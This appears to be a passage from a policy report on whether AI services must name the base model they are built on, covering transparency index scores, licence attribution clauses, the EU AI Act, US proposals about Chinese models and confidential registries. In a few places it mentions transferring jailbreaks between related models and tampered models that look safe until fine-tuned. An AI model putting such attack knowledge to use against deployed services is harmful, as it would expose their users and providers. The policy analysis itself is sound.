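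They also suggest that a closed model may be the better choice for users with little technical expertise, such as the law firm, because these users may face more successful attacks even on a well-protected platform and won't inspect, host or adapt the model themselves. The firm does gain from lower prices and from the provider's ability to specialise the model. Whether that outweighs the additional risk depends on how well the provider defends the service.

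### How much developers disclose

A developer can publish a model's weights while saying very little about how it made them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 major developers on 100 questions about their models, training and business practices. The five that released the weights of their main models scored higher on average than the eight that didn't. But among those five, IBM scored 95, while DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26.

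Alibaba's low score matters to downstream providers because so many of them start from Qwen. If Alibaba never disclosed what was in Qwen's training data, a provider can't tell its customers. Customers could still test the base model if the provider named it, but they would have large gaps in their knowledge of its history.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this exaggerates the decline because the researchers kept only nine of the earlier questions unchanged and made several others stricter. Some of the decline is real, since a few companies stopped publishing certain facts. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies were also less willing to take part, with 30% of those the researchers contacted submitting a report, down from 74%.

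One new question in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is whether the developer discloses which models its own model derives from, including any "teacher" whose outputs it learned from. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the group of four questions that includes this one. They may have trained their models from scratch and not said so clearly enough to earn the point, so a zero doesn't prove that they built on other companies' models.

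Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were far more open than the rest and took the top three places. Business customers may be asking for this information, or the companies may see openness as a way to win their trust. Wan and colleagues think the large differences between companies depend more on how much each one cares about transparency than on any general pressure to disclose. One company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a business that sells to enterprises.

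Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) assessed how 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release, and also found uneven progress. It warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private recipients instead of the public. If a provider disclosed its base model privately, the disclosure could be useful if it reached the provider's customers, but outside researchers wouldn't know whom to warn. Both assessments cover the organisations behind foundation models, so neither measures how many downstream providers name the model they started from.

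## What must be disclosed under licences and laws?

A provider may have to name its base model under the model's licence or, in some places, by law. The rules differ most in whom the provider has to tell, and many don't apply to a company that lightly fine-tunes a model and sells it as a hosted service.

### Licences that require a name

A developer that publishes a model's weights can attach conditions to their use. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) applies to anyone who distributes the model or a derivative of it, or who offers a product or service that contains either. They must supply a copy of the licence and prominently display "Built with Llama" on a website, in the product's interface or in its documentation. These requirements apply to businesses of any size, so the contract-review company would have to comply from its first customer if it had started from Llama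 instead of Qwen.

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains what counts as displaying the Llama attribution "prominently". A company that launches an online tool can put the attribution in the first few sentences about the tool on an "about" page. Mentioning Llama only on the last page of a four-page article, or in a footnote, isn't enough.

The licence also requires anyone who trains, fine-tunes or improves a model with Llama and makes it available to start the model's name with "Llama". Taken literally, this covers a fine-tuned contract assistant, but the FAQ seems to limit the rule to separate models trained on Llama's outputs. In the FAQ's examples, online tools built on Llama need only the notice.

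An attacker learns the model family from the notice and the generation from the attached licence, but not the exact checkpoint. Llama 3.1 came in three sizes, each with a base and a chat version, which leaves only six candidates. The attacker would still have to guess among them, because jailbreaks made on one size of Llama 2 mostly failed on models derived from another size.

Kimi K2.5's licence is the permissive MIT licence with one addition. A commercial product or service that uses the model or a derivative must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The clause applies to use, so it covers hosted services, but only very large ones. At $100 a month per lawyer, the contract assistant would need more than 200,000 subscribers to exceed the revenue limit. The required notice names the model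 more exactly than Llama's does.

Composer 2 launched without displaying that name, and some users asked why. The omission doesn't prove that Cursor broke the licence, because Moonshot said it had authorised Cursor's use of the model, and a developer can agree different terms with a particular customer.

Moonshot changed its terms for Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a "Model as a Service" business that takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, together with its affiliates, now needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. In effect, these companies have to tell Moonshot that they are using Kimi K3, whether or not they tell anyone else.

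The conditions of Apache 2.0, the licence for many Qwen models, Ai2's OLMo and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, apply only when someone distributes copies of the model or a modified version. The distributor must pass on the licence and existing notices, and mark any files they changed. A hosted service keeps the model on its own servers and sends customers only replies, so it distributes no copies and the licence doesn't require it to give them any notice.

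| Licence | What triggers the duty | What the company must provide | Hosted services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Distributing the model, or offering a product or service that contains it | "Built with Llama" and a copy of the licence | Covered at any size |
| Kimi K2.5 (added clause) | Commercial use above 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | "Kimi K2.5" in the interface | Covered above either limit |
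| Apache 2.0 | Distributing copies | The licence, existing notices and a note of changes | Not covered |

Other licences have intermediate disclosure requirements. One from the Chinese developer MiniMax, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, requires anyone offering a product or service that uses the model to provide a copy of the licence.

The strictest of these naming rules, Llama's, is becoming less important. Meta released its new open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, according to its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (Meta, 2026). Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, called this "markedly different from Llama, from a licensing perspective" (quoted in Saini, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, 2026). A provider that moves from Llama to Muse Glimmer no longer has to name its base model.

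Licences are also a weak way to inform customers, because customers aren't parties to them. If a provider leaves out the Llama notice, Meta can end the provider's licence, but the law firm, as a customer, can't. The provider would then have to delete the model and stop using it. Before ending the licence, Meta would have to discover the omission, perhaps with a provenance test, and decide that the case was worth pursuing.

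### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its disclosure duties on the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 53 sets out what the developer owes to three different audiences:

- Regulators can request technical documentation about the model's training, testing and evaluation.
- Downstream providers get enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII lists the minimum, which includes the model's architecture, size, licence and acceptable uses, and where its training data came from.
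- The public gets a summary of the content used for training.

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, is exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Alibaba would therefore not have to give the contract-review company any special documentation for a small Qwen model under Apache 2.0, but it would still have to publish a training summary. Llama 4 probably doesn't qualify for the exemption, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines don't count a licence as open-source if it restricts use above a certain number of users.

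A company that modifies somebody else's model can become a model provider itself. The guidelines, which show how the Commission reads the Act but don't bind the courts, set the limit at

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{base}},$$

where $C$ is the computing used for training. If the company can't find out how much the base model took, it uses a third of $10^{23}$ operations as the limit, or a third of $10^{25}$ if the base has systemic risk. Its duties then cover only its own modification.

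Training compute is roughly $6ND$ operations for a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens. If the contract assistant's base model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the company fine-tuned all its weights on 150 million, the fine-tuning used about 1/120,000 of the base model's compute. That is 1/40,000 of the threshold for becoming a model provider. Cursor says its own training for Composer 2 used about three times the base model's compute, which is nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model, Cursor has to meet Article 53's duties for it in the EU, even though it keeps the weights private.

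One of those duties requires a company that modified an earlier general-purpose model to name it under "model dependencies" in the Commission's template for the public training summary. So the EU's public naming duty falls on providers that retrain heavily, whose services are probably the hardest to attack using the base model. This limits the security risk of disclosure, but it misses the lightly tuned services that are most likely to share the base model's flaws, so it gives researchers little help in finding whom to warn.

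Below the limit, the contract-review company must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system if this isn't obvious, but it doesn't have to name its base model. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* criticises this gap. Its tests showed that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove official Chinese guidance from the replies, and it warns that Europeans could encounter such content without knowing where the model came from.

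The Act is stricter about "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Annex IV requires their providers to document any pre-trained systems they used and how they modified them. This record is for the authorities, so providers disclose the base model to them without publishing it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal left Article 53's duties in place.

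The main change for model developers in 2026 was that, from 2 August, the Commission could fine them for breaking Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which had applied to new models since August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### The House report and American proposals

The strongest American pressure to name base models comes from concern about China. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the results of a seven-month inquiry by Republicans John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee, and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee. In their foreword, which Garbarino's committee published, they complain that companies can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They compare this with Huawei's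 network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove.

The report uses Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as examples. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, with one handling about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and another summarising about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the report's complaint that the origin of Anysphere's Composer 2 became public only through an independent developer.

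Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. That is a good argument for requiring some kind of record of use, since nobody can trace free models through sales figures. The comparison with Huawei is a weaker argument. DoorDash said that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately.

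The report's 12 recommendations include a provenance standard for models, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Bot Mutiny adds that the ban would cover federal systems, with a narrow waiver process. These are only proposals, and a provenance standard could specify what a company has to record without specifying who can read it.

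A procurement ban could indirectly require disclosure, because a contractor can't promise that it uses no Chinese models unless its suppliers tell it what their products are built on. Senator Tom Cotton asked for a ban of this kind in July. His office noted in a letter that large defence contractors write software with Cursor's tools. He warned that such models may contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances", according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. Gloaguen and colleagues' tampered models looked safe until someone fine-tuned them, which gives his concern some support but isn't evidence that any Chinese developer has tampered with a model in this way.

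The most direct proposal would make US companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The aim is to discourage the use of these models through publicity, without new restrictions. It was unclear in late November whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Moolenaar welcomed the proposal and said that risks remain even when a company runs a Chinese model on its own computers.

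Congress is also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

China's embassy in Washington accused the administration of politicising trade and technology. In *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chinese industry experts said the House inquiry would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Even the chairmen accept that low cost is a reason companies choose Chinese models. Airbnb said it runs "overwhelmingly" on American models and uses Chinese ones only through approved American hosts, which keep its data separate. The committees agree that hosting in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

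A rule about Chinese models also has to define what counts as one. *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Cisco research found a country-of-origin label can hide the earlier models a model was built from. Thomson Reuters says it uses a "substantially retrained" version of Qwen. Officials would have to decide whether enough retraining makes such a model American, and whether a company that buys an American model must ask which model its developer started from.

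A more basic weakness of the website plan as a security measure is that it covers only Chinese models. A customer whose assistant is built on Gemma or Llama would find a warning about a flaw in the base model just as useful, but would learn nothing under the plan.

### China's debate about open releases

Providers that depend on Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi also have to consider whether China will keep allowing these releases. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them. He thinks a growing cyber threat to China's own interests could lead it to restrict releases. He considers fear of political dissent a less likely reason because the state already closely controls the domestic internet.

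Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see a policy taking shape under which developers would release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. Analysts quoted by Shen (2026) also think China may decide some models are too dangerous to publish. These are forecasts, and Chinese companies were still publishing powerful models in the summer of 2026.

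If restrictions left no better model available, a provider might stay on an ageing checkpoint, and attackers would have longer to study it.

China's 2023 measures require any model offered to the public there to appear in a public registry before launch, according to War on the Rocks. The Cyberspace Administration has since told companies that build apps on a registered model to display the model's name and registration number. But a company that registers its own fine-tuned model under a new name may still reveal nothing about the base model.

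### Telling only the people who need to know

None of the licence terms or EU duties described here exempts a provider that fears naming its base model would help attackers. The AI Act protects trade secrets and requires authorities to keep the information they receive confidential and secure, but it doesn't address transfer attacks. In the American debate, "security" mostly means dangers inside Chinese models and dependence on China. Reuters reports that officials wanted to avoid angering industry or Beijing, but mentions no concern that a company's website notice would also tell attackers which model to practise on.

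Some of these rules could work without public naming, depending on what they are for.

| Purpose | Who has to know the base model |
|---|---|
| Crediting the developer | The public |
| Discouraging Chinese models through publicity | The public |
| Showing users whose views may shape the replies | Everyone who uses the product |
| Letting a business test the base or look for shared flaws | Business customers |
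| Enforcing a ban in federal contracts | The contracting agency |
| Warning services about a flaw | Whoever passes on the warnings |

For the last three purposes, a confidential record would work nearly as well as a public one. The more people who saw it, the sooner it would be likely to leak. If each customer independently has a 1% chance of leaking the name in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with five customers and 87% with 200. An attacker could also become a customer. A provider could reduce that risk by giving the name only to established businesses that sign a confidentiality agreement, but this wouldn't work for a provider that sells subscriptions to anyone with a credit card.

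Telling a regulator which base model a service uses involves fewer people than disclosing it publicly. It could also help an outside researcher who finds a flaw in a model but doesn't know which services use it. The researcher would report the flaw to the regulator, which would search its records and warn the affected providers without revealing their names to the researcher. The records would need to identify exact checkpoints, and someone would have to keep them current. They would also be a valuable target for attackers, since one theft would expose the base model of every service listed.

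The EU's database of high-risk AI systems already has a non-public section for uses such as policing and border control, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. But the AI Act doesn't require a similar register of the base models behind ordinary services, so a regulator that learned of a flaw in Qwen would have no list showing that the contract assistant was affected.
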